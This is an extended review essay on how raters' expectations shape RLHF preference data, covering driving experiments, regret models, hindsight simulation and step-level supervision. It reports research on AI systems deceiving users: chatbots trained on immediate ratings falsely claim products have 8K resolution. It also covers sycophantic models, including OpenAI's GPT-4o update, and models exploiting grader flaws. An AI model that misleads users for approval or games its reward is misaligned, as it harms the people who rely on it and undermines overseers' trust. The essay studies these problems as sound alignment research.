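Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had contractors compare one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots. The contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. In the racing game *Enduro*, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it has little success to learn from. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. An agent that learned from their choices did better than a standard algorithm that learned from the game's own score.

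Marklund and Van Roy cite another result in the same paper as a sign that people's choices reflect anticipated reward. The reward functions learned for the simulated robots gave positive scores to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. Christiano and colleagues offered this as a possible explanation for results with 1,400 comparisons. But a computer program made those comparisons by picking whichever clip had the higher true reward. It did not predict later reward, so the pattern can arise without foresight by the rater. The *Enduro* observation does concern people, but it is a remark about one game, with no comparison group.

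### The driving experiment

A better test changes what people expect and keeps the clips the same. Sylee Dandekar and colleagues ran one for *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One watched a simulated car obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, knowing that their answers were meant to improve a self-driving car.

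Both clips in a pair showed legal driving along the same route for the same length of time, but one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. In one pair, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other. Although the overtaking succeeded, a rater who doubted that the car would manage it again had a good reason to prefer the clip where it stayed behind.

Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, such as a choice between normal driving and a crash into a guardrail. The researchers then removed eight at random to leave 46 in each group. For each person, they averaged only the answers the person marked as extremely confident.

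People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, corrected for multiple comparisons). Cliff's delta, a measure of how far two groups differ, was 0.31. If we ignore ties and pick one person from each group at random, the one who had seen the crash would have the stronger preference for the cautious clips about two times in three. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.23 for the crash and 0.85 for the good driving). The crash may account for most of the difference, but the groups were too small to tell.

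The videos do seem to have changed what people thought of the car. Right after watching, participants wrote down which skills the car still needed to learn, and the language model GPT-4 used these answers to rate how safely it drove. GPT-4's ratings were lower for the group that had seen the crash.

The new beliefs may not have caused the new ratings, because watching a crash may also make people care more about safety. That change in values would shift their ratings in the same direction. Another group that watched a different car crash would help to separate the two explanations.

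Counting only confident answers is another weakness. Dandekar and colleagues argue that online workers who report low confidence are often rushing or not paying attention. But participants reported their confidence after watching the video, so the video may have influenced which answers counted. The filter also removes close calls, where expectations could matter most.

Finally, most participants had years of driving experience to help them judge how well a car would drive, whereas someone rating medical advice has to guess what a stranger will do after reading it.

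### What mistaken beliefs cost

The regret account assumes that people compare each action with the best possible behaviour. Dandekar and colleagues instead assume that people compare it with the behaviour they expect from the agent after training:

score of a clip = sum over steps of [Q_b(s, a) − V_b(s)]

This is the formula for cumulative advantage, with the behaviour the rater imagines, b, in place of the best possible behaviour.

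Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one leads to a state where the agent can make a winning move worth 1 or a losing move worth −1. A rater who expects perfect play will prefer the risky action. But if the trained agent makes the losing move 60% of the time, the risky action earns −0.2 on average, and the rater should have preferred the safe one.

For a fixed set of clips, the ideal beliefs are therefore those that lead to the best agent training can produce, though that agent may be far from perfect. This standard is theoretical, and nobody is expected to compute it. Marklund and Van Roy's method is instead designed to recover people's values even when their beliefs are wrong. Correcting raters' beliefs can produce an agent that acts well without revealing what the raters value.

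Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let δ be the rater's error about the value of one action in one state, and let γ be the discount factor, by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. Then:

lost return ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

The error changes the agent's behaviour only if it makes a worse action look better than the best one. The worse action must then be within δ of the best, so each wrong choice loses the agent at most δ. With discounting, even an agent that made this choice at every step would lose at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, or δ / (1 − γ). If δ is 0.5, that is 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99. The loss is much smaller if the agent rarely visits the state in question. If it spends 1% of its discounted time there, the limits fall to 0.05 and 0.5.

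The proof assumes that raters compare single steps without noise, that the agent obeys every comparison, and that it learns what to do in each state separately. The last assumption doesn't hold for language models, because training on one prompt also changes their answers to others. A rater's mistake about one symptom could therefore affect advice about many.

To see what happens with a less capable agent, the researchers simulated one on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliffs worth −200 each. The agent moved at random some of the time, as a stand-in for any limit on its abilities. The simulated raters judged clips according to how much randomness, or noise, they believed the agent had. These are the average returns after training:

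| Noise the rater assumed | Agent with noise 0 | Agent with noise 0.1 | Agent with noise 0.3 | Agent with noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The agents with noise 0, 0.3 and 0.5 did best when raters had correct beliefs about them. When raters wrongly assumed that the two noisiest agents were perfect, those agents learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell off. But the agent with noise 0.1 did better when raters assumed it was perfect than when they knew the truth.

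Larger errors in the assumed noise were not always worse, either. For the agent with noise 0.5, assuming noise of 0.1 did more harm than assuming none. Assuming no noise gave the best average return across the four agents, about −0.4, while the other assumptions gave between −2.1 and −2.8. On this grid, a lab that knew nothing about its agent's limits would have done best to let raters assume the agent had none.

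Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations or showing them its current behaviour between rounds of training. They add that the behaviour shown should be representative, because a lab that hid the agent's failures would be manipulating its raters.

### Changing how raters judge

The same beliefs can affect ratings more or less, depending on what raters think they should judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with participants who had already learned the delivery game's rules and rewards. Besides training people to calculate partial return or regret, they tried two lighter interventions. In one, they showed one of these numbers beside each clip without telling people to use it. In the other, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage people to judge by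 partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage them to judge by regret.

The table gives the share of choices that matched each account, first in the group without the intervention and then in the group with it:

| Intervention | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Number shown beside each clip | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training in the same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
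| Training, then a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Without any intervention, people's choices matched regret better than partial return in all four experiments, so people seem to look ahead by default. This may be why asking about "decision-making" changed so little. People also found the regret lesson more convincing than the partial-return lesson. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained in the same game rated their agreement with the regret rule at 6.3 on average and with the partial-return rule at 4.2. Yet in both groups, about three-quarters of choices followed the rule that had been taught.

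The groups were small, with about 40 people each in the experiment that displayed numbers and only nine or ten in the others. The significance tests treated every choice as independent even though each person made about 50, so they probably overstate the certainty of the smaller experiments' results. In the rewording experiment, the researchers discarded data from 33 of the 60 participants, who had misunderstood the game or not paid attention.

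The wording of a question can have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that move the van to a random place, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where the van ended up, including any good or bad luck. The question did not significantly increase how much people considered this, but it did shift their choices towards regret, a measure of how good a decision was regardless of luck.

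Raters who follow an account closely also don't always produce more useful data. In the same game, a learner that assumed partial return recovered worse reward functions from people trained to judge by partial return than from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems.

They suggest collecting answers to different questions and combining them. Answers based on partial return can show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while answers based on regret can show that buying a ticket is a bad decision. A similar method might help split a chatbot reply's score into how much raters like the text and what consequences they expect. A lab could ask raters which reply is better overall, and separately which is better ignoring anything that happens afterwards. If reply A led by 1 on the first question and by 0.4 on the second, the remaining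 0.6 would come from expected consequences. The subtraction works only if the answers to both questions are equally noisy and raters really can ignore the future. When the question about the delivery game asked only about immediate outcomes, a third of choices still didn't match partial return. The 0.6 would also combine how likely the rater thinks each consequence is with how much they value it.

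### Asking about the effects of advice

Some researchers do ask raters of text to consider its later effects. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 161 teachers, human resources staff, counsellors and people in similar jobs. The raters read posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline, each with two popular human replies and two written by the AI models GPT-4o and GPT-5. They ranked the four replies by overall effectiveness. Then they imagined the poster following each reply's advice for several months, and ranked the replies again by long-term benefit.

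Raters ranked the AI replies above the human ones on both overall effectiveness and long-term benefit, and the gap was wider for long-term benefit. GPT-4o and GPT-5 ranked about the same on overall effectiveness, and GPT-4o's lead on long-term benefit was not statistically significant.

In a second study, 49 raters compared human and GPT-4o replies that an AI model had revised, in some cases following experts' suggestions. A human reply that the AI revised without experts' suggestions ranked highest overall but third for long-term benefit, where a revised GPT-4o reply ranked first. The sample is small, but if the difference is real, an overall ranking leaves out some of what raters think about the longer term.

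These rankings still don't show what raters expect to happen, because "most beneficial" depends on both what a rater expects and what they consider a benefit. Raters also have to imagine that the person follows the advice, while taking into account how hard it would be to stick to. In the symptom example, raters mainly have to predict whether the user will act on the advice.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) separates two predictions more clearly. Its raters ranked responses by how much the person asking would want them now, and by how much they would help that person make progress, even if less comforting. A reassuring reply could do well on the first and badly on the second. Neither ranking is the rater's own overall preference, so these rankings alone don't show how much expected progress matters to raters when they pick the better reply.

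### Stated priorities and rewarded features

More often, researchers compare ratings with what people say they care about. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated how important qualities such as factuality, helpfulness, creativity and safety were to them in AI responses. They then talked to several AI models and scored the responses from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses.

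Length was the feature most strongly associated with higher scores, although the survey did not ask about it. Among responses to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.14 fewer.

Safety is the quality closest to a judgment about consequences, since the survey described safe responses as ones that "do not risk harm". On average, people rated its importance at 80 out of 100. Words of caution in a response made almost no difference to its score (0.05 points), but they also had almost no connection with how safe people thought the response was. The small difference in scores therefore doesn't show that people were insincere about safety.

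Chen and colleagues found the same difficulty across all seven qualities they analysed. They first measured each quality from the text, for example by counting phrases that signal caution or several viewpoints. People who considered a quality more important gave this measure only 0.09 points more weight on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers then added a second measure, based on how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the response. When both measures were included, people who considered a quality more important gave these perceptions 0.85 points more weight. Stated priorities are therefore somewhat related to ratings, but mainly through impressions that are hard to measure from the text.

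People's requests in their own words were more informative about length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less. But adding such requests to a model that predicts which of two responses a person will score higher improved its accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%.

None of these measures records what people expected a response to cause. A participant may rate a long answer highly because they think it will probably solve their problem, or because it looks thorough. Either reason could produce the same score, and the survey included no question that would distinguish them.

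An experiment like the driving study could test whether raters' beliefs change their ratings. In the symptom example, researchers could tell half the raters that 2% of users with the symptom are seriously ill and the other half that 10% are, then have everyone compare the reassuring reply A with reply B, which advises a check-up. If both groups chose B equally often, beliefs about illness would not be affecting the ratings. If B's lead were 0.8 larger in the second group, researchers could also learn about raters' values. The chance of illness differs by 0.08 between the groups, so B's advantage over A would be worth 0.8 / 0.08 = 10 units more for a seriously ill user than for a healthy one. This calculation assumes that raters believe the figures and that the figures change nothing else in their judgment.

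## Do immediate ratings match later results, and does hindsight improve them?

Raters who judge a response by the results they expect from it are making a forecast. Researchers can check that forecast by recording which response people prefer, letting them act on one, and seeing what happens. Few studies have done all of this, but those that have suggest that people are often poor judges of what will help them. One remedy is to ask for ratings later, after people have seen the actual or simulated results.

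### Preferred plans and helpful plans

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. In the study, 126 people answered maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans that language models had written. For each of 300 questions, people saw two plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly. They then had three minutes to follow one of the two plans, which the researchers chose at random regardless of their pick. From 4,388 attempts, the researchers estimated which plan in each pair worked better, allowing for differences in users' skill.

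The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one in 52.0% of the maths pairs and 55.7% of the trivia pairs, where chance would give 50%. People also did no better with the plan they had personally chosen, so different plans suiting different people doesn't explain these near-chance results. Six reward models picked the more helpful plan between 51% and 60% of the time.

Some flaws in a plan only show up when someone follows it. In one example, users had to find where the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team, originated. People preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but for one user that search led to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it got the right answer. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failures on unhelpful plans and found that most came from carrying out a correct step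 badly, so checking the plans for errors would have missed them.

Everyone in this study had the same goal, so their choices were almost entirely forecasts of which plan would help more. The figures probably somewhat understate how well people forecast. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the researchers will sometimes have labelled the wrong plan as more helpful, and even a perfect forecaster would have scored below 100%.

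### Foresight value and hindsight value

Poor forecasts are a bigger problem when the chatbot can influence them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, analyse this by separating a conversation from what the user does afterwards. The user's utility is the sum of the rewards in that later period, with more distant rewards counting for less. Two estimates of it are possible when the conversation ends:

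foresight value = sum over states s of b(s) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = sum over states s of P(s) × EU(s, z)

Here z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and EU(s, z) is the expected utility if the world is in state s and the user acts on z. The two formulas differ only in their probabilities. The first uses b, the user's beliefs after the conversation, and the second uses P, the beliefs of a simulator.

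Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and there is a 30% chance that the one on offer has it. A suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If a chatbot honestly reports the 30% chance, the shopper expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from buying, so they don't buy and get 0. If the chatbot falsely says the television has 8K, the shopper might become 95% sure of it, expect 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and buy.

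The false claim has a foresight value of 0.9, compared with 0 for the honest answer. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the lie, which is a case of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. But the simulator doesn't take the conversation as input, so the simulated television still has a 30% chance of having 8K. This gives the false claim a hindsight value of −0.4, compared with 0 for the honest answer. A more convincing lie makes the purchase more likely but doesn't improve the simulated television.

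Researchers, including Wen and colleagues in 2024, had already warned that RLHF could teach models to mislead their raters. Liang and colleagues add a training method they call hindsight simulation. A user talks to the chatbot and acts on what it said. A simulator then generates a result, which the rater sees before comparing two conversations.

### The shopping task

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in a simulated shop. Each customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or nothing. A table lists the price and eight features of each product, with some features marked as unspecified. Only the chatbot can read the table, so the customer has to ask it about the products.

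The customers and the results were simulated too, both by the language model Llama-3.1-70B. It chose what to buy and then judged which of two chatbots had given better service. The chatbots were two much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which were trained on 10,000 of these comparisons.

True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,500 for a suitable product when the cheapest was $1,000 would score 0.67.

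When Llama-2 was trained on immediate ratings with a reward model, its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. At least 71% of its customers must have bought something unsuitable, and they would have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight ratings instead raised average utility to 0.18. In one example where no television had 8K resolution, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings said that none did.

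The researchers saw the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Hindsight training on the shopping task also helped a little with other subjects. On a set of tests for invented facts, Llama-3 averaged 44% accuracy before training, 43% after training on immediate ratings and 50% after hindsight training.

### What 200 people thought

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for the shopping task and assigned half to each of two versions of Llama-3. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate measured how often they returned it.

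| | Standard training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen no meaningful difference between these chatbots, but with hindsight, people rated one of them more than a point higher.

Immediate ratings were sometimes informative, though. For the chatbot with hindsight training, people who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to get higher utility, while the other chatbot showed no significant correlation. This makes sense if satisfied customers of a truthful chatbot usually have good reason to be satisfied. It also means that raters' reliability depends on the chatbot they are rating, so a lab can't establish it once and for all.

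The results are strong for this kind of task, but the task favours hindsight. The models were small and are now old, and a simulated customer gave all the training feedback. More importantly, the chatbot could usually look up the most important fact, whether a television had 8K, in a table. Hindsight mostly corrected false statements about the present. In the symptom example there is no such table, and even an honest chatbot may not know what will happen.

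The study also could not test whether hindsight reveals what people value, because the researchers assigned each participant a requirement. It shows that developers can use hindsight to train a chatbot to serve a goal that is already known.

### Approval in real use

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

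OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. In its early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it based on the users' response, and later described this as "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

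So users can approve of a model in a short trial even though it has a serious fault. But we can't tell from this episode how far ratings diverged from results, since OpenAI's account has no figures on how users fared. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the clicks may not have been the main cause.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to analyse more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as those in which Claude scripted every message in a romance.

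Some transcripts contained signs that the distortion had actually happened. Approval was well below average when it affected value judgments or actions, as when a user sent a message that Claude had drafted and then felt it wasn't really theirs. But approval was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because cases of the first kind were often identified by users' expressions of regret. It also points to a limit of hindsight, because people who never discover that they were misled have nothing to regret. Sharma and colleagues also had no ratings of alternative replies, so they couldn't show that users preferred the distorting replies to better ones.

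In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful and understanding than the others, but those who used it were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people.

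The drop in satisfaction was small, and the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory. Still, a lab that used the ratings from after each session to choose between these chatbots would pick the sycophantic one. Users might also choose it for themselves. When 500 other people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, and they tended to say it understood them best.

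Following advice doesn't show that it was good for someone either. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had sought personal advice said they had followed it, as did 59.5% of the control group, whose chats had also produced some suggestions. Personal advice at first left people with slightly lower well-being than a chat about hobbies did, but there was no detectable difference at the follow-up.

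On a five-point scale of how much the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it scored about one point higher than people who hadn't. But the gap was just as large for advice about hobbies, and people who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, so the gap doesn't prove that the advice works.

Other trials measure the effects of using AI without comparing them with ratings. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 625 people gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and the longer break reduced loneliness and increased social interaction. All of them had been willing to stop for $40 a week, so the trial did not include people who valued AI more than that.

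People can also benefit from an app they use more than they have to. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a purpose-built well-being app on university students, who were required to use it twice a week but used it 3.5 days a week on average. Compared with a control group, they became less lonely and felt a stronger sense of belonging, but these effects were very small, at 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations.

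### Sound advice and bad luck

Waiting for results can also mislead raters, because a sound decision can turn out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles along with how each one turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better when the result was good, an effect called outcome bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first of the five experiments with 692 people instead of the original 20 and found the same bias.

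More data can correct for ordinary luck. In the symptom example, the chance of recovery was 0.6 after reply A, which reassures the user, and 0.8 after reply B, which advises a check-up. Suppose a rater sees one user who received each reply and judges only by whether they recovered. B's user does better in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of such pairs, A's user does better in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, and the rest are ties. A rater can be misled by a single pair, but B clearly wins over many pairs. If the rater saw 100 users for each reply, the chance that A's group would have at least as many recoveries as B's would be about one in a thousand.

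Rare disasters are different because the reply that does more harm on average can still leave most users better off. Suppose reply A does no harm 98% of the time but leads to a missed illness, a harm of 100, in the other 2%. Reply B always causes some worry, a harm of 1. The average harm is 2 for A and 1 for B, so B is the better reply. But in 98 of every 100 pairs of users, the one who received A is better off.

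Suppose raters see one pair at a time and choose by the Bradley-Terry formula. They prefer A 73% of the time when its user is unharmed and almost never when its user has a missed illness. They therefore choose A in 0.98 × 0.73, or about 72%, of pairs, and collecting more pairs won't change that. If they saw the average harm from each reply instead, they would choose B 73% of the time. Which reply they favor depends on whether they judge individual results or the average.

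The mistake arises when a learner attributes each verdict to the reply. If the learner instead attributed the verdict to the results the rater saw, it would learn that worry is 1 unit worse than no harm and that a missed illness is far worse than worry. It could then weigh each result by how often that result happens.

Used this way, hindsight could help recover how people value outcomes, because raters are in effect comparing consequences instead of responses. But simple comparisons could not show whether raters consider a missed illness 20 or 100 times as bad as worry, because nearly all of them would choose the worry in either case. Measuring that ratio requires gambles with stated probabilities, or averages like the ones above.

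### Errors in the simulator

Hindsight simulation replaces the rater's forecast with the simulator's, which may also be wrong. Liang and colleagues tried a much weaker simulator, Llama-2-7B, which was also the chatbot's own model. Average utility was 0.12 with this simulator, 0.18 with the large one, and −0.71 with immediate ratings. They argue that a simulator's mistakes do less damage than a rater's because the chatbot's reply can't influence the simulator's mistakes.

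But a mistake that the chatbot didn't cause can still be harmful. Suppose the simulator estimates a 70% chance that the television has 8K, when the true chance is 30%. Its value for the purchase will be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, when the true value is −0.4. Training will then reward a chatbot for talking shoppers into buying the television.

The simulator also has to predict how people will act in response to the reply. A simulated patient who always books an appointment when told to would make "see a doctor" look like a perfect reply. During training, a chatbot could learn phrases that work only on simulated users.

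Predicting how well a response will help people is hard even in simple tasks. Balepur and colleagues had an AI agent based on GPT-4o follow the same plans as their participants. The plan that worked better for the agent also worked better for people in 57.3% of the maths pairs and 62.7% of the trivia pairs. The agent's results predicted which plan would work better for people only slightly more accurately than people's own preferences did.

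### Long delays

How long raters should wait depends on how much the distant future matters. Liang and colleagues prove a bound for raters who see the true results of the first N steps after a conversation. The utility difference they see between two chatbots is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward in one step. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and N = 50, the error is at most about 0.05. With γ = 0.99 it could be as large as 60, and getting it down to 0.05 would take about 750 steps. If each step is a day, that is two years.

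OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, so ratings collected after two years would describe a model that few people still used. Information about people's values would stay useful for longer. If former patients can say how they weigh a missed illness against months of worry, their answers can help train later models, even though the replies they received came from an obsolete one.

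Some long-term effects also do not come from a single reply. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the effect of about ten conversations, and nobody could say which conversation made a participant's friends seem less satisfying. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages.

### People who never saw the conversation

A user can be happy with a reply, both immediately and years later, even if it harms someone else. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied advice about personal conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people read a made-up conflict and an AI reply to it. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both experiments, people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, but were less willing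 to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship after receiving them, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second.

Asking these users again a month later might not help. Someone convinced they were right may still be pleased with the advice, and nobody asks the friend still waiting for an apology. The utility that Liang and colleagues define also includes only the user's own rewards.

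How much harm other people suffer is less clear. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, not whether anyone apologized. In their first experiment, the comparison reply agreed with online readers that the user was in the wrong, so part of the gap may be because criticism made people more willing to apologize. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with neutral ones in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, they found no increase in blame towards the other person and no drop in willingness to see that person's side.

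A simulation could also show the rater what happens to the friend. The rater would then judge partly on the friend's behalf, and the lab would have to decide how much the friend's interests should count.

### Learning from harm

Researchers understandably avoid letting people follow bad advice, though that would be the surest way to learn its effects. Luettgau and colleagues used a second model to check every message from GPT-4o and replaced any that it flagged as harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. The researchers also chose not to vary the stakes of the advice because they considered this ethically very challenging. Cheng and colleagues kept to fairly minor conflicts for a similar reason. These precautions also remove the cases from which people rating advice in hindsight would learn the most.

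Following up with people who would have used a chatbot anyway is easier to justify, provided they consent. But those people choose what to ask and whether to act on the answer, so their results don't show what would have happened with a different reply. Finding that out requires assigning replies at random, which is easiest to justify when experts can't tell in advance which of two replies is better.

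Even then, some users receive the worse reply. Suppose one reply leads to a missed illness in 2% of cases and another in 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a trial would need about 2,300 users for each reply, and the worse reply would cause about 23 more missed illnesses than the better one. A simulation would harm nobody, but building one would require already knowing the two rates.

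## Should training reward the steps or the final result?

In mathematics and programming, a program can check an answer at once, which avoids the delays and risks of following up with users. Developers who train models on such tasks must decide whether to reward only the final answer or also the steps leading to it.

### Two meanings of "outcome"

Outcome supervision rewards only the final result. The "outcome" here is usually a correct answer, not a consequence in the world. Process supervision instead gives feedback on each step.

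*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) defines outcome supervision more broadly. It includes judgments of the overall quality of a model's reasoning, and treats comparisons of whole trajectories as an extension. Under this definition, a rater who prefers the reassuring reply about the symptom is giving outcome supervision, even without knowing any of the reply's consequences.

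When a task has a known right answer, nobody needs to learn what people value. The difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which steps deserve credit for the result. But people's beliefs can still affect the labels, because someone who labels a step may be predicting what it will lead to, just as someone who rates a reply may be.

### Valid steps and promising steps

A step label can record whether the step is true and follows from what came before, or how likely the step is to lead to the right answer. These often differ. A line of algebra may be correct but useless, and a solver who makes an error may still reach the right answer by noticing it later.

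Predicting whether a step will lead to a solution requires beliefs about what follows, but checking whether the step is correct doesn't. A clever substitution may be promising for an expert and hopeless for a beginner, even though the algebra is equally correct for both.

Labelling guidelines don't always separate whether a step is valid from whether it leads to the correct answer. *VersaPRM* (2025) says a good step should be correct and go in a reasonable direction, even if that direction later proves wrong, as long as the approach was logical. This is close to a pure validity label. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark the first "major mistake" in a solution, meaning a step that contained incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The second test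 requires looking ahead, which was easy enough here because the problems were for schoolchildren and the labellers could see a reference solution.

Automatic labels for steps usually predict whether a step will lead to the right answer. In a common method, a model finishes the problem many times from a given step, and the label depends on whether those attempts succeed. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a step can be wrong even if a correct answer is reachable from it. These labels therefore become a worse guide to whether a step is valid as the model gets better at repairing errors.

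### The early experiments

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two approaches on a language task. They used GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems, and a 70-billion-parameter language model. Versions rewarded for correct final answers got 23.5% of the test problems wrong, and versions trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong.

The models differed more in their reasoning than in their final answers. Among solutions with correct final answers, 12.4% contained an incorrect step when the model was trained directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% when it was trained with step labels. These estimates are rough because labellers often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both labellers saw it, the figures are 2.1% and 0.5%, and if one labeller is enough, they are 22.8% and 7.1%.

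Uesato and colleagues also trained two kinds of reward model. One learned from people's judgments of whether the steps so far were correct. The other learned only from whether each solution ended in the right answer, so its score at each step predicted whether the solution would succeed. The second model's predictions agreed more closely with people's step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. Training on its scores, instead of directly on final answers, reduced the share of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning to 5.5%. The researchers warned that the agreement with step labels might be specific to their dataset. In a short word problem, an early error usually makes the final answer wrong, so judging whether the steps so far are correct is nearly the same as predicting whether the answer will be right.

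In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI then compared process and outcome supervision on MATH, a set of much harder problems. They report that process supervision clearly outperformed outcome supervision, with their best system solving 78% of a representative sample of the test problems. They also released the 800,000 human step labels they had collected. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also points to a safety benefit in rewarding reasoning that people endorse.

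Developers have since had success with rewards for final results alone and have become warier of learned step-graders. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on such a grader's scores can exploit the grader's flaws without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a similar criticism and adds that when models act as agents, for example by using software tools, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. Researchers then have to estimate this from the eventual result, so the step label becomes a forecast again.

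### How much final results reveal about steps

Human step labels are expensive, so it matters whether final results could replace them. Suppose a dataset contains n solutions of H steps each, and gives the total reward for each solution but not the reward for any step. A learner can search for the step rewards that best reproduce the totals, then train a model on those estimates as if they were human labels.

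The obvious danger is that errors cancel. The learner might overrate an early step and underrate a later one by the same amount, so that the totals still fit. Jia and colleagues prove that this does limited damage. With high probability, the error in the predicted return of a policy is at most, up to a constant factor,

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

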